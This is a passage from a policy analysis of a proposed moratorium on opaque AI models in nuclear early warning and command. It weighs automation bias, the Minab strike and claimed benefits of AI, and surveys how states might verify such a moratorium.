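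Participants tended to accept AI outputs that matched what they already thought and were more likely to set aside those that didn't. One said of an output, "It confirmed what we were already thinking". Few groups stopped to ask what the model assumed or how they would notice an error. Pogrebna and Paul report these as participants' reflections and give no rates, so the workshop shows that specialists can trust AI selectively but doesn't measure how often they do. Saltini's earlier project at the same organisation, in 2023, instead used two tabletop games to explore how states might escalate or step back when they believed an adversary had put AI into its nuclear command system.

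If officers trust a model only when it confirms what they expect, that would undermine one of the best arguments for AI in early warning, that it could stop a false alarm. Suppose a tense week of reports has led officers to expect an attack. They would accept a warning from the model, but if it classified the signal as sunlight on cloud, they would wonder whether the enemy had fooled it. The model could then make them more confident that an attack was under way but could hardly make them less so. One workshop participant had the opposite worry, that a low predicted probability of war might tempt leaders to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

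Groups do not necessarily correct this. Participants said that authority drifted towards whoever spoke confidently, and that a question was hard to reopen once a provisional consensus had formed. A clear graph from a model could have the same influence as a confident colleague, and nobody in the room could be sure that the model's explanation of its confidence was true.

### The Iran campaign and the school in Minab

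The 2026 US war with Iran is the largest recent example of commanders using AI advice under time pressure. US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, an Army unit of about twenty people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign.

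On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* puts the death toll at 168, including more than 100 children. The building had once been part of a neighbouring military compound. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and most of what is known comes from officials who described it to Bloomberg.

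By their account, the main error had been in a database for years. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises the Bloomberg report, satellite images had long shown walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database, which kept listing the site as military. The order for an overwhelming opening assault then left less time to check targets, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians.

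AI's role is less clear. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The head of Central Command said humans kept final authority over what to strike. Public reporting does not establish that an AI model selected the school, or that a slower process without AI would have spared it.

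If the officials are right, though, Minab shows a kind of over-reliance that did not appear in the aircraft experiments. Staff went wrong by assuming that the software was doing a check it had never been built to do, not by accepting a wrong answer from a model. Nuclear warning officers could make the same assumption about a system that combines satellite and radar data, and conclude that both sensors agreed because it showed no caution. Palantir has since built tools to re-examine old intelligence and flag inconsistencies, which might have caught this error but will also give staff more reason to expect the software to catch future errors.

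Evidence from Israel's campaign in Gaza is weaker. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) repeats the claim that officers spent as little as 20 seconds checking names from an AI system called Lavender before approving a strike. The claim comes from six unnamed intelligence officers, and Rautenbach calls it largely unverified. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong and that the results reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, commanders chose to tolerate errors, and a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented that.

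Conventional targeting also differs from nuclear warning in ways that limit the comparison. In Iran, officers had a long list of targets and could have delayed striking any one of them with little consequence. A nuclear alert involves a single decision, and the people making it may believe they will lose their missiles if they wait.

### How a person can be in control and still unable to judge

Suppose a president has seven minutes to decide, as in Blair's timetable, and receives a one-page summary from a language model. The page makes 20 factual claims, each with a link to a report. If checking a link takes 30 seconds, checking them all takes ten minutes. In the two or three minutes that Lewis allows, one person could check four to six. Advisers could divide the work, but combining their findings would also take time. The president would still make the decision, but it would rest mostly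 on claims that nobody had checked.

Filtering limits the decision further. If the model reduced twelve possible responses to three, the president could reject all three but could not easily choose a fourth that no one had mentioned. The president also would not know to ask for a report that the model left out. More time would help only if someone used it to examine the original material.

Having a second person approve a decision adds little if both people read the same summary. The officers who dismissed the false attack warning of June 1980 could draw on knowledge that did not come from the warning, as could Petrov in 1983. Even an alert, well-trained person who sees only a model's conclusion has nothing to compare it with.

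Officers and leaders also have incentives to agree with a warning. Participants in the European Leadership Network workshop thought leaders would fear missing a real attack more than overreacting to a false one. An officer who passes on an AI warning is following the system, but one who overrules it takes personal responsibility if the missiles turn out to be real. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar quoted in TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, expects very short timelines to give military planners "stronger incentives to rely on AI".

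AI could also give people more time to think. A classifier that identified a launch a minute sooner would give commanders another minute, provided they did not use it to act faster. But officers can use the extra time well only if they can check the model's output, which is possible with a narrow tool that shows its measurements and mostly impossible with a language model's briefing. For a supporter of the moratorium, this is the best reply to the claim that the type of model doesn't matter if humans are in control.

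Little is known about how well officers would oversee either kind of tool. The simulations tested models without people in charge, and the aircraft experiments tested cadets and civilians with simple advice about a single picture. Rautenbach proposes experimental wargames in which human players face the same crisis with and without AI support, repeated enough times to compare the results. If researchers ran such games with serving warning officers and included false alarms that the AI classified as real, they could measure how many the officers accepted.

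## Could restricting AI make nuclear war more likely?

A moratorium would make nuclear war more likely if the models it kept out would have prevented more mistakes than they caused. Some people with experience in government think they would. Chris McGuire, who wants AI throughout NC3, told ChinaTalk that the slogan "no AI in NC3" is "profoundly wrong". Christopher Ford, who led US arms control diplomacy in 2020, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) that an AI adviser only has to improve on what a president has now, which is a few minutes and a short menu of prepared options.

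Ford's test is fair, but it can also support a ban on neural networks, because little would be lost if simpler software brought the same improvement.

### Fewer false alarms

Messmer argues that carefully controlled AI in early warning could help leaders avoid escalation, because a model can recognise patterns faster than a person and analyse more of the data. Hays reports that the US military is exploring AI to separate real threats from space debris and solar reflections. Nobody can write a rule for every cloud and sun angle, and learned models outperform written rules at many kinds of image recognition.

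Software has filtered missile-warning signals for decades. According to Hays, the first US missile-warning radars, designed in the mid-1950s, already filtered cluttered signals automatically, and by the 1970s satellites were separating rocket plumes from the background. The right comparison is therefore between a neural network and the best filter whose rules people can read, and there seems to be no public figure for the difference in performance.

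A better image classifier would probably have helped in only one of the four famous false alarms, the Soviet one of 1983. In November 1979 the false data were realistic. Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons: A Commonsense Approach to Understanding Costs and Benefits*, thinks an AI that combined all the warning data would "almost certainly" have read the false data as a real attack. The 1980 fault arose at a stage after the sensors, and a real rocket set off the 1995 alarm.

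Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, has a more original idea, an algorithm that looks for evidence that an alert is false. People have played this part before. During a NATO exercise in 1983, the US general Leonard Perroots chose not to raise readiness when parts of the Soviet forces went on alert. A presidential advisory board later called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Sankaran would train the algorithm on past false alerts, but there are few of those. A plain checklist program could do much of the work:

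- Is anyone running a test?
- Do the direct sensor readings agree with the display?
- Is the number of missiles plausible?
- Has another country announced a launch?

Each question would have helped to expose at least one of the four false alarms, and none needs a neural network.

AI might also notice a failing sensor early, from small changes in its noise or temperature. Hays rates such monitoring as low risk, and the draft moratorium set out earlier would allow it for maintenance. But during an alert, a warning that a satellite is probably faulty amounts to advice that the attack is not real. Simple checks, like the one NORAD added to its messages after June 1980, can also catch many faults.

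Messmer's position is closer to supporting a moratorium than it first appears. She warns that there is little data from nuclear crises to train AI on, and that a false alarm from a model nobody can explain could be devastating. She expects AI to help only if people understand its risks better, which is roughly the condition for ending a moratorium.

### More time to decide

Many supporters of AI in early warning hope mainly that it will give leaders more time to decide. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that software which recognised a launch sooner would let leaders reason carefully instead of relying on snap judgement.

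In Blair's timetable, about three minutes pass between the first detection and the warning teams' report, so AI could save roughly three minutes at most at that stage. Saving all three would still be valuable, since it could give a president ten minutes instead of seven. The next five minutes are spent reaching the president and the advisers, and better telephones might shorten that step as much as AI would. Software cannot make radars detect a missile before it rises above their horizon. Sankaran expects AI to bring only "incremental improvements" to a system that is already fast.

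For the saved minutes to help, the president also has to be able to use them. Hays warns that faster software could tempt officers to act before a second sensor has confirmed the attack, which would leave less time to think. He recommends putting resilience ahead of speed.

### Manoeuvring missiles and old equipment

Hypersonic glide vehicles strengthen the case for AI. After a rocket launches the vehicle, it glides through the atmosphere and can turn, so warning software cannot calculate its target from a fixed arc. Satellites also send back more data than analysts can read.

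The alternative to a neural network is conventional software rather than human analysts. Computers have tracked manoeuvring aircraft since SAGE in the 1950s, using rules that people wrote. A neural network may well track a glider better, but its data cannot include a turn the glider has not yet made. Lin makes the general point that machine learning cannot create facts missing from its data. More sensors along the route might help more than a better model.

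Among warning tasks, missile tracking is probably where a strict moratorium would do the most harm. The draft would ban an opaque model that predicts where a missile will land, because the prediction helps officers judge an attack. Such a model might also be among the first to qualify for an exemption. On every test flight, testers can compare its predicted position with the real one seconds later, and Lin lists a clear right answer among the signs of a lower-risk use.

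Old equipment is also dangerous. Hays writes that engineers designed the US system in the 1960s for a world without anti-satellite weapons on today's scale or a China approaching nuclear parity. A moratorium on neural networks would still allow the replacement of radios, computers, satellites and rule-based software, whereas a halt to all modernisation would leave failing parts in place. The moratorium could cause delays if contractors had already built a new system around a learned model, which is a reason to settle the rules before signing contracts. New digital equipment also gives attackers ways in that analogue machines did not.

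### Advice about options and adversaries

Ford thinks AI could help a president change a prepared plan, for example to spare some targets and add others. Planners cannot easily rework a plan in a few minutes, and the president might want to know how many civilians each version would kill. AI's help with this would be a humane improvement.

Most of the work of comparing strike options does not require an opaque model. A database of targets and an ordinary program for calculating blast and fallout could do it, and engineers could inspect both. A language model might help by turning the president's spoken question into a query, as long as a staff officer could see the query before running it. The president would still have to make the hardest judgment, whether the attack is real, before choosing between targets.

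Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, wants AI to forecast how an enemy would react. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, imagines US planners who are considering a conventional strike on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. A model of Chinese decision-making might give them these odds:

| Chinese response | Chance |
|---|---|
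| Large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| Nothing | 20% |
| A nuclear strike on the US base in Guam | 10% |
| A nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

Peters would have humans make the decision, with the model's forecast as one input. He argues that if models can predict reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them.

The forecast puts the chance of a nuclear response at 12 per cent, but nobody could check whether AI models can estimate such chances accurately. To distinguish a true 12 per cent from 3 or 30, researchers would need dozens of similar wars between nuclear powers, and there have been none. Human experts' forecasts are no better tested, but a percentage sounds like a measurement in a way that "they might go nuclear" does not.

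The same technology could be used more safely to look for possibilities that planners have missed. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes running a language model through hundreds of simulated crises to explore how escalation might develop, not to predict it. Planners could do this in peacetime, when they would have weeks to question the results, and the draft moratorium would allow it. But it would ban Peters's second use, in which a commander asks the model to rank nuclear strikes by how likely each is to end the war.

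### Which benefits need a black box?

| Benefit | What simpler tools could do | What a neural network might add |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting sunlight and debris | Written filters and a second kind of sensor | Recognition of patterns that nobody has written rules for |
| Finding faulty equipment | Error checks and direct sensor readings | Earlier signs of slow failure |
| Saving time | Written classifiers and faster calls | Perhaps a minute or two |
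| Tracking gliders | Written tracking software and more sensors | Possibly better short-term predictions |
| Changing a strike option | A database and damage calculations | Questions in ordinary language |
| Exploring an enemy's reactions | Wargames with human players | Hundreds of runs at low cost |

Only the last two rows clearly depend on an opaque model, and neither is early warning. In the first four rows, a neural network might do better than the simpler tool, but nobody outside government knows by how much.

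That amount could grow. Horowitz's subtler objection concerns a "trust gap", a period when a technology has become better than people believe. In the American Civil War, Union generals distrusted repeating rifles that already worked, and their army probably fought worse as a result. A moratorium might likewise keep out a good model for years, while officers failed to recognize false alarms that it would have caught.

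Governments could narrow this gap without deploying a model by running it on live warning data, hiding its output from the officers on duty, and counting afterwards how many false alarms it would have rejected or added. Horowitz concedes that a little too much distrust of AI may be useful in missile warning because it guards against automation bias.

### Why fewer false alarms could be more dangerous

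Suppose that AI does cut the number of false alarms. The danger also depends on how often leaders believe the ones that remain:

expected number of believed false alarms = number of false alarms × chance that leaders believe each one

In a hypothetical example, an existing system produces ten serious false alarms a decade, and leaders have a 1 per cent chance of believing each. An AI system produces only two in the same period.

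| System | False alarms a decade | Chance of belief | Expected number believed | Chance that leaders believe at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 10 | 1% | 0.10 | 9.6% |
| AI, with officers as sceptical as before | 2 | 1% | 0.02 | 2% |
| AI, with officers who trust it more | 2 | 10% | 0.20 | 19% |

The AI system removes four-fifths of the danger if officers stay sceptical, but doubles it, despite the system's better record, if they come to trust it ten times as much. The break-even point is about 5 per cent. Such a rise in trust is plausible because people check a reliable machine less carefully. Horowitz adds that a state which trusted its software completely might put fewer officers on watch.

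However, the average chance that officers believe a false alarm can rise even as the danger falls. Suppose that eight of the ten original alarms were obvious mistakes, each with a 0.25 per cent chance of being believed, and the other two were convincing, each with a 4 per cent chance. An AI that removed the eight obvious ones would raise the average from 1 to 4 per cent without making officers more gullible. The expected number of believed alarms would fall by only 20 per cent, from 0.10 to 0.08, despite the removal of 80 per cent of the alarms, because officers were already unlikely to believe the obvious ones.

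A government that wanted to justify a new warning model would therefore have to measure both numbers. Developers usually report the first. Measuring the second requires exercises in which officers face convincing false alarms without knowing they are false.

### The risk of missing a real attack

A system that dismissed every alarm would never cause a war through a false alarm, but it would be useless for warning. If it missed a real attack, leaders could not take shelter or get bombers into the air. The effect on deterrence matters more, because a rival that thinks it can destroy a country's missiles before anyone notices has more reason to try.

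The value of missing fewer real attacks depends on whether the country could still retaliate after one. In the example, suppose leaders order a launch after one in 100 of the false alarms they believe. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 10 in 10,000 per decade with the existing system and 20 in 10,000 with the trusted AI system. Suppose also that the AI misses fewer real attacks. This hardly affects a rival's thinking if the country has submarines that would survive an attack, but it matters a great deal if all the country's missiles are in silos.

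| Country and system | Mistaken launch | Deliberate attack by a rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure submarines, existing system | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Secure submarines, AI system | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Silos only, existing system | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Silos only, AI system | 20 | 5 | 25 |

All the figures are invented and are given as chances in 10,000 per decade. The AI system makes war more likely for the first country and less likely for the second, so the same moratorium could help one and harm the other.

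Leaders who expect to lose all their missiles most need good warning, but they are also the most likely to fire when they believe a false alarm. If the silo-only country's leaders launched after five in 100 believed alarms, the second result would reverse, with totals of 75 for the existing system and 105 for AI. The assumption that AI misses fewer attacks is the hardest to test.

Real governments seem to face the same temptation. Horowitz expects states that are confident they can retaliate to take fewer dangerous risks with AI, and suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might take more. Forces that can survive an attack are the better remedy for such a state. Lin notes that a country without silo-based missiles would have less to fear from false warnings, whatever software it used.

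The United States is in the first group for now, so fear of a missed attack is a weak reason for it to accept opaque warning models. McGuire worries that this could change within five to ten years if AI helps rivals find American submarines. His fellow guest Pranay Vaddi does not think that is close. Ford points out that Russian and Chinese submarines, which patrol smaller protected areas near home, might become detectable first.

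### Would rivals stop?

Officials who support restraint in principle often fear that only their own country would practise it, and they could not easily check whether a rival had stopped. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, call it understandable that policymakers don't want to give up a valuable future capability. They cite Russia's Perimeter system and its nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, as evidence that other states accept risks the United States would not. Saltini and Pan likewise expect states that feel weaker to accept more risk from AI for the sake of faster decisions.

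This argument is strong for weapons but much weaker for warning systems. A better Russian fighter aircraft would put American pilots in more danger, but a Russian warning system with fewer false alarms would make Americans safer. If Russia rushes an unreliable model into service, the United States gains nothing by doing the same, because it would then face two sources of accidental war. McGuire accepts part of this point: "If other countries use systems prone to accidents, that's very bad for us."

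Restraint would be a disadvantage in two cases. First, an opaque model might be much better at detecting attacks, and a country with vulnerable missiles would give up some deterrence by not using it. Second, a rival might use AI to find submarines and mobile missiles, which would threaten the other side's ability to retaliate. The moratorium would not cover that second use, so a government could keep competing in that area and still leave neural networks out of its warning centre.

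Competition could still defeat a moratorium politically, because leaders who believe they are in a race may not consider what they would gain by winning. But if Scharre and Depp are right about the Pentagon's priorities, the race may be slower than those leaders think.

### Is the debate aimed at the wrong target?

Ford is more worried about AI in conventional war than in nuclear command. He calls the 2024 US-Chinese statement on human control of nuclear weapons "low-hanging fruit", since few leaders would want to let a machine decide whether to use them. In a conventional war, however, software that picks targets might recommend striking a command post that also controls nuclear forces. The country under attack could conclude that a nuclear strike was beginning and that it had to use its own nuclear weapons before they were destroyed. Lin gives a similar example, in which an AI with authority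 to attack satellites disables some that serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

The complaint about low-hanging fruit applies to pledges about the launch decision, but a moratorium would also cover warning and advice. Ford's larger point is harder to answer, because a moratorium limited to NC3 would not affect the targeting software. It would make the danger from that software worse only if governments treated the moratorium as a solution and did nothing more. They could address part of the problem separately by requiring a senior officer to approve any strike on a target with a nuclear role.

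### An automated American response

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that new Russian and Chinese weapons are leaving US leaders too little time to respond. They suggest an AI system with predetermined responses that, unlike a decision-support tool, "detects, decides, and directs" US forces (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux*, 2019). An enemy could then not expect to escape retaliation by killing the president. They repeated the proposal five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, citing China's growing arsenal and Russia's nuclear threats.

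Some evidence suggests that automated threats work. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. When a computer would carry out the threat, the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe it, and the politicians were 9 points more likely to favour backing down. The politicians did not find the automated threat more believable on average. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less certain about it.

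Even so, they advise NATO countries against building such a system. Depp and Scharre also advise against it and would instead strengthen the forces that can survive a first strike. McGuire thinks Russia has Perimeter because its leaders don't trust their own people to carry out a launch order, a problem he does not see in the United States.

In the earlier example, human doubt stopped all but one in 10,000 serious false alarms from leading to a launch. An automated system that acted on warning alone would launch every time it classified a false alarm as a real attack. To be as safe as the existing system in the example, it could make that mistake only once in 10,000 years.

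## Could other countries check that a moratorium was being kept?

Other countries could not verify a moratorium with the methods available today. They could learn which programs a state admits to using, and might occasionally catch it in a lie, but they could not establish that its warning centres contained no neural network. They might eventually verify a narrower promise that covered only the program that raises the alarm, if states designed that program for inspection.

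### Test explosions, missiles and software

Saltini takes the 1992 US halt to nuclear tests as a precedent. She credits it with helping to win American support for a treaty against all tests, and hopes that a pause on neural networks would give governments time to discuss methods of verification. But a test halt is unusually easy to check, because an underground explosion sends out seismic waves, whereas installing a neural network in a warning centre produces no such signal. Seismic stations thousands of kilometres away can record the waves without anyone's permission. Foreign stations recorded North Korea's first test, in 2006, even though its yield was less than a kiloton.

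Inspectors under older treaties also had something physical to measure. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty banned, looked identical from the outside to the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons, so inspectors could tell them apart with a radiation detector (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Inspectors can also measure how far a plant has enriched uranium. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted computations from prohibited ones.

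For reasons like these, Lin calls any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command "fundamentally unverifiable". An inspector would have to see the code that was actually running, and a country determined to cheat could disguise the code's purpose.

Warning software can be small and quick to change, which makes checking even harder. A launch classifier with ten million weights, at four bytes each, would take up 40 megabytes. Someone could bring it into a building on a memory card and delete it before an inspection. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that a state could also update its software after the inspectors left, much faster than it could build missiles.

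Inspection could also weaken deterrence, because an inspector who learned which signals the software dismisses would know how to disguise an attack. Finding a neural network would not prove a violation, since the draft moratorium set out earlier would allow the same model in missile defence. Inspectors would have to establish what officers used it for. They might also disagree about where to look. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that in China "NC3" refers mainly to software, while in the United States it refers to a whole infrastructure.

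### Methods built for large training runs

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements addresses the secret training of very large models, not the use of opaque models in nuclear systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, but only for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

A launch classifier needs far less computing. Suppose its training takes 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, which would be ample for many image classifiers. One Nvidia H100, the chip that researchers in this field use as a unit, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

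10¹⁹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for policing AI development. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), would start monitoring training runs at 10²² operations, a thousand times what it takes to train the classifier.

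Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate how small a computing site can be before satellites stop being useful. The last row extends their figures to a single chip.

| Size of site | Power | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
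| 100 H100s | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1 H100 | 1 kilowatt | Nothing |

They leave out ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards, and either could run a small classifier.

Other methods built for data centres have similar gaps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of all the traffic between an AI data centre and the outside world, but does not cover undeclared computers. In a warning centre, even a record of when traffic rose could be a military secret. Baker and colleagues expect power meters to miss small deployments, whose power use would fall within the meters' margin of error. They think that security features in AI chips, or devices that intercept data between chips, might work for small deployments of the most advanced models. These tools are therefore more promising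 for a language model that briefs leaders than for a classifier that needs no special chip.

A moratorium on nuclear uses has one advantage over a treaty on AI training, because it concerns software in service at a limited number of warning and command centres. Rivals already know where many of these centres are. Inspectors would not need to search a whole country for a hidden computer, but they would need permission to enter some of its most secret buildings.

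### Declarations, records and informants

Governments could start with national declarations, which need no new technology. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. A declaration reveals only what the government chooses to include, but it gives inspectors a specific claim to test, and if they later find something it left out, they can prove the government lied. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declared 97 production facilities, which inspectors could then visit, though a factory is much harder to hide than software.

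Procurement and budget records are also available now. The Defense Innovation Unit's September 2026 request showed that the Pentagon wanted software to combine satellite and radar data, with full automation as an option. But such records mostly help in checking the governments that publish them. They also wouldn't show a classifier that a few military engineers had trained on existing computers, because there would be no contract for it.

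Intelligence agencies and whistle-blowers could reveal what the records leave out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistle-blower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of agreement. Baker and colleagues are more doubtful about small deployments, because so few people need to know about them. If each person had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 86 per cent for a project involving 2,000 people but 2 per cent for a team of 20. The chance might be lower still for a nuclear warning team, since its members have passed security checks and could face long prison sentences for disclosing secrets.

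Spies might obtain the software by breaking into the warning network. That would be the most direct evidence, but a state that discovered the intrusion could easily mistake it for preparation for an attack.

### Demonstrations and inspections

A state could instead demonstrate its software on agreed test cases. If it declares a written rule requiring 20 seconds of heat, inspectors could supply recordings of heat lasting 19 and 21 seconds and check that only the longer one raises an alarm. Such tests would catch crude lies, and states could start them soon with simulated data. They would miss a network trained to imitate the declared rule. If the network departed from the rule on one input in a million, it would have a 99 per cent chance of passing 10,000 random tests. The state could also demonstrate one program and use another, which Scher and Thiergart identify as a central difficulty in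 testing another country's models.

Inspectors inside the building could check more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as "currently deployable", though they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest form of auditing it discusses includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception. The researchers who proposed this form considered it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". A warning centre would be harder to inspect than a commercial data centre, because its owner would have to trust the inspectors with military secrets.

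A trusted intermediary could reduce that problem by examining the system and reporting only whether it complied. The intermediary might be an international agency, as in civilian nuclear inspections, but every major intelligence service would want to recruit the agency's staff. It might also be a machine. Arms-control researchers have designed "information barriers" for warhead inspections, in which a detector takes a measurement inside a sealed box and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

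Physicists have also proposed a method that avoids recording the secret at all. Suppose a genuine warhead would add t neutron counts to a detector. The owner secretly preloads the detector with N − t counts, and the inspector then exposes it to the warhead under test, which adds m:

final count = (N − t) + m, which equals N if m = t

The inspector sees N, apart from small random variation, and learns nothing about t. The inspector chooses at random which set of detectors to use on the test object and which to use on a warhead already accepted as genuine, to stop the owner from preparing the detectors to match a fake.

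Only part of this idea applies to software. An intermediary could confirm that two programs were identical without revealing either, but someone would first have to read one of them to check that it contained no neural network. A warhead's neutrons also depend on the material inside it, and nothing comparable would show that the program running a week after an inspection was the one that passed.

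Two states could do the reading and comparing in a shared testing facility, where each could test the other's programs without being allowed to take a copy home. Scher and Thiergart discuss data centres secure enough for both sides to trust, which they admit is "a tall order". Even then, the tests would not show what was running in the real warning centres. More realistically, engineers from both countries could start by using the facility to build a dummy warning system, hide a neural network in it and see whether inspectors could find it.

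### Proof of which software is running

The simplest way to detect a change in software is with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a hash function computes from a file of any length. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) ran the Book of Genesis, nearly 40,000 words, through a common hash function and got 64 characters. Changing one letter would produce a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. An inspector could therefore record the hash of a secret program and use it to check for changes later, without keeping a copy of the program.

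Hashing is mature technology, but it shows only that a file has not changed. A computer could be rigged to report the hash of an approved program while running another. The inspector needs hardware that both sides trust to report accurately what is running, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a determined government. Most of the methods they describe need years of research. Few governments would want a rival's chip in their warning centre, however good its security features were.

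Constant monitoring could itself be dangerous. CNAS warns that a routine software update on the eve of a conflict could trigger an alert and lead other states to suspect a violation. A state repairing a faulty warning program during a crisis might appear to be preparing something worse.

Mittelsteadt also suggests monitoring the faint electromagnetic radiation that a running computer gives off, which changes when the code does. Spies can use the same radiation to steal information, so a command centre is a poor place to try this. For a simple alarm program, CNAS mentions a better option, storing it in read-only memory. Changing the program would then require replacing a physical part, which an inspector could seal.

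Looking for AI chips would be easier but would prove little. Mittelsteadt recommends it as a first check but accepts that ordinary processors can also run AI. These processors would be fast enough for many small classifiers.

### An inspector tries to clear one alarm

Suppose two states declare that no neural network can raise an attack alarm, the electronic message that summons senior officers to an attack conference. An inspector visits one of them and uses a method Mittelsteadt devised for military drones. The host divides its system into "verification zones", which the inspector may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay closed. The inspector must assume that every quarantine zone contains AI.

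The host opens the alarm unit. It contains a few thousand lines of readable code and no large tables of unexplained numbers, so the inspector is satisfied that it has no neural network inside. The inspector then traces each connection that can make the unit send an alarm.

| Connection | What the inspector finds | Could a network raise the alarm this way? |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | An older rule-based program, open to inspection | No, as long as nobody changes it |
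| Satellite | A closed processor | Yes |
| Test computer | A cable that staff have unplugged | Only if someone reconnects it |
| Duty officer | A button | Only by persuading the officer |

The satellite connection is the main obstacle to verification. The host country keeps the processor on that connection closed to inspectors because its settings would reveal the faintest launch the satellite can detect. If a neural network in that processor classifies hot spots as missiles, it can trigger an alarm even when inspectors can fully read the alarm unit.

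The host could rewire the unit so that an automatic alarm needs both a satellite track and a radar track. The inspector would then have to check only the radar connection, because a network on the satellite side could no longer raise an alarm alone. But in Blair's timetable radar confirmation arrives only between minutes 10 and 15, so officers would still want an earlier alert from the satellites, and the declaration would not cover that alert. The new wiring would also let a hidden network block an alarm by classifying a real missile as sunlight.

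Mittelsteadt's method accepts an instruction that comes from a person, so it would not detect if a duty officer had read a language model's summary on another screen before pressing the button.

Before leaving, the inspector hashes the code and seals the unit. Colleagues must repeat the work at every other site that can raise an alarm. The inspectors could then certify only that, on the day of each visit, no network could raise the confirmed alarm without a matching radar track or a person's action. That is more than Lin's verdict suggests is possible, but much less than the draft moratorium requires, because the draft covers any network that helps officers judge an attack.

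Even this limited result is possible only if engineers can divide the system neatly into zones. Mittelsteadt concedes that many existing systems are too interconnected for that, and that the changes could take years. States already replacing their warning equipment could build in an inspectable alarm unit far more cheaply now than add one later.

### Is an unverified promise worth making?

Lin thinks states can reduce the risks from their own AI through self-restraint, even though he expects no verifiable agreement. If a government believes an opaque model would cause dangerous false alarms, it has a reason to keep the model out of its early warning and command systems whatever its rivals do.

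An invented example shows when this argument works. Suppose two rivals both use opaque warning models, and each model adds 10 in 10,000 per decade to the chance that a mistaken launch starts a nuclear war. A model may also deter some deliberate attacks on the state that uses it. The table shows, in the same units, how the risk to one state would change if it gave up its model.

| Risk of deliberate attack that the model removes | Change if only this state gives it up | Change if both states do |
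|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −20 |
| 15 | +5 | −5 |
| 25 | +15 | +5 |

In the top row, the state is safer without the model even if its rival cheats, so it doesn't need verification. In the bottom row, it would refuse a moratorium even if everyone else kept it. Verification could change the outcome only in the middle row, where each state gains if both comply but loses if it complies alone. States whose forces could survive an attack are probably closest to the top row.

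The usual objection to a moratorium is that fear of cheating would undo it. CNAS finds that mutual restraint in war has generally depended on fear of how an enemy would respond, so states need some way to see whether the enemy is complying. The 1925 ban on gas warfare had no inspectors, but soldiers would notice a gas attack. CNAS expects that an adversary probably could not see whether limits on AI in nuclear command were being kept.

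Suspicion could also change what leaders think the model is worth. If they heard that a rival had secretly installed a neural network, they might conclude that the rival's engineers had found a large benefit. A state in the top row could then believe it was in the middle row. Contractors and military commands that wanted the technology would have a strong incentive to encourage that belief.

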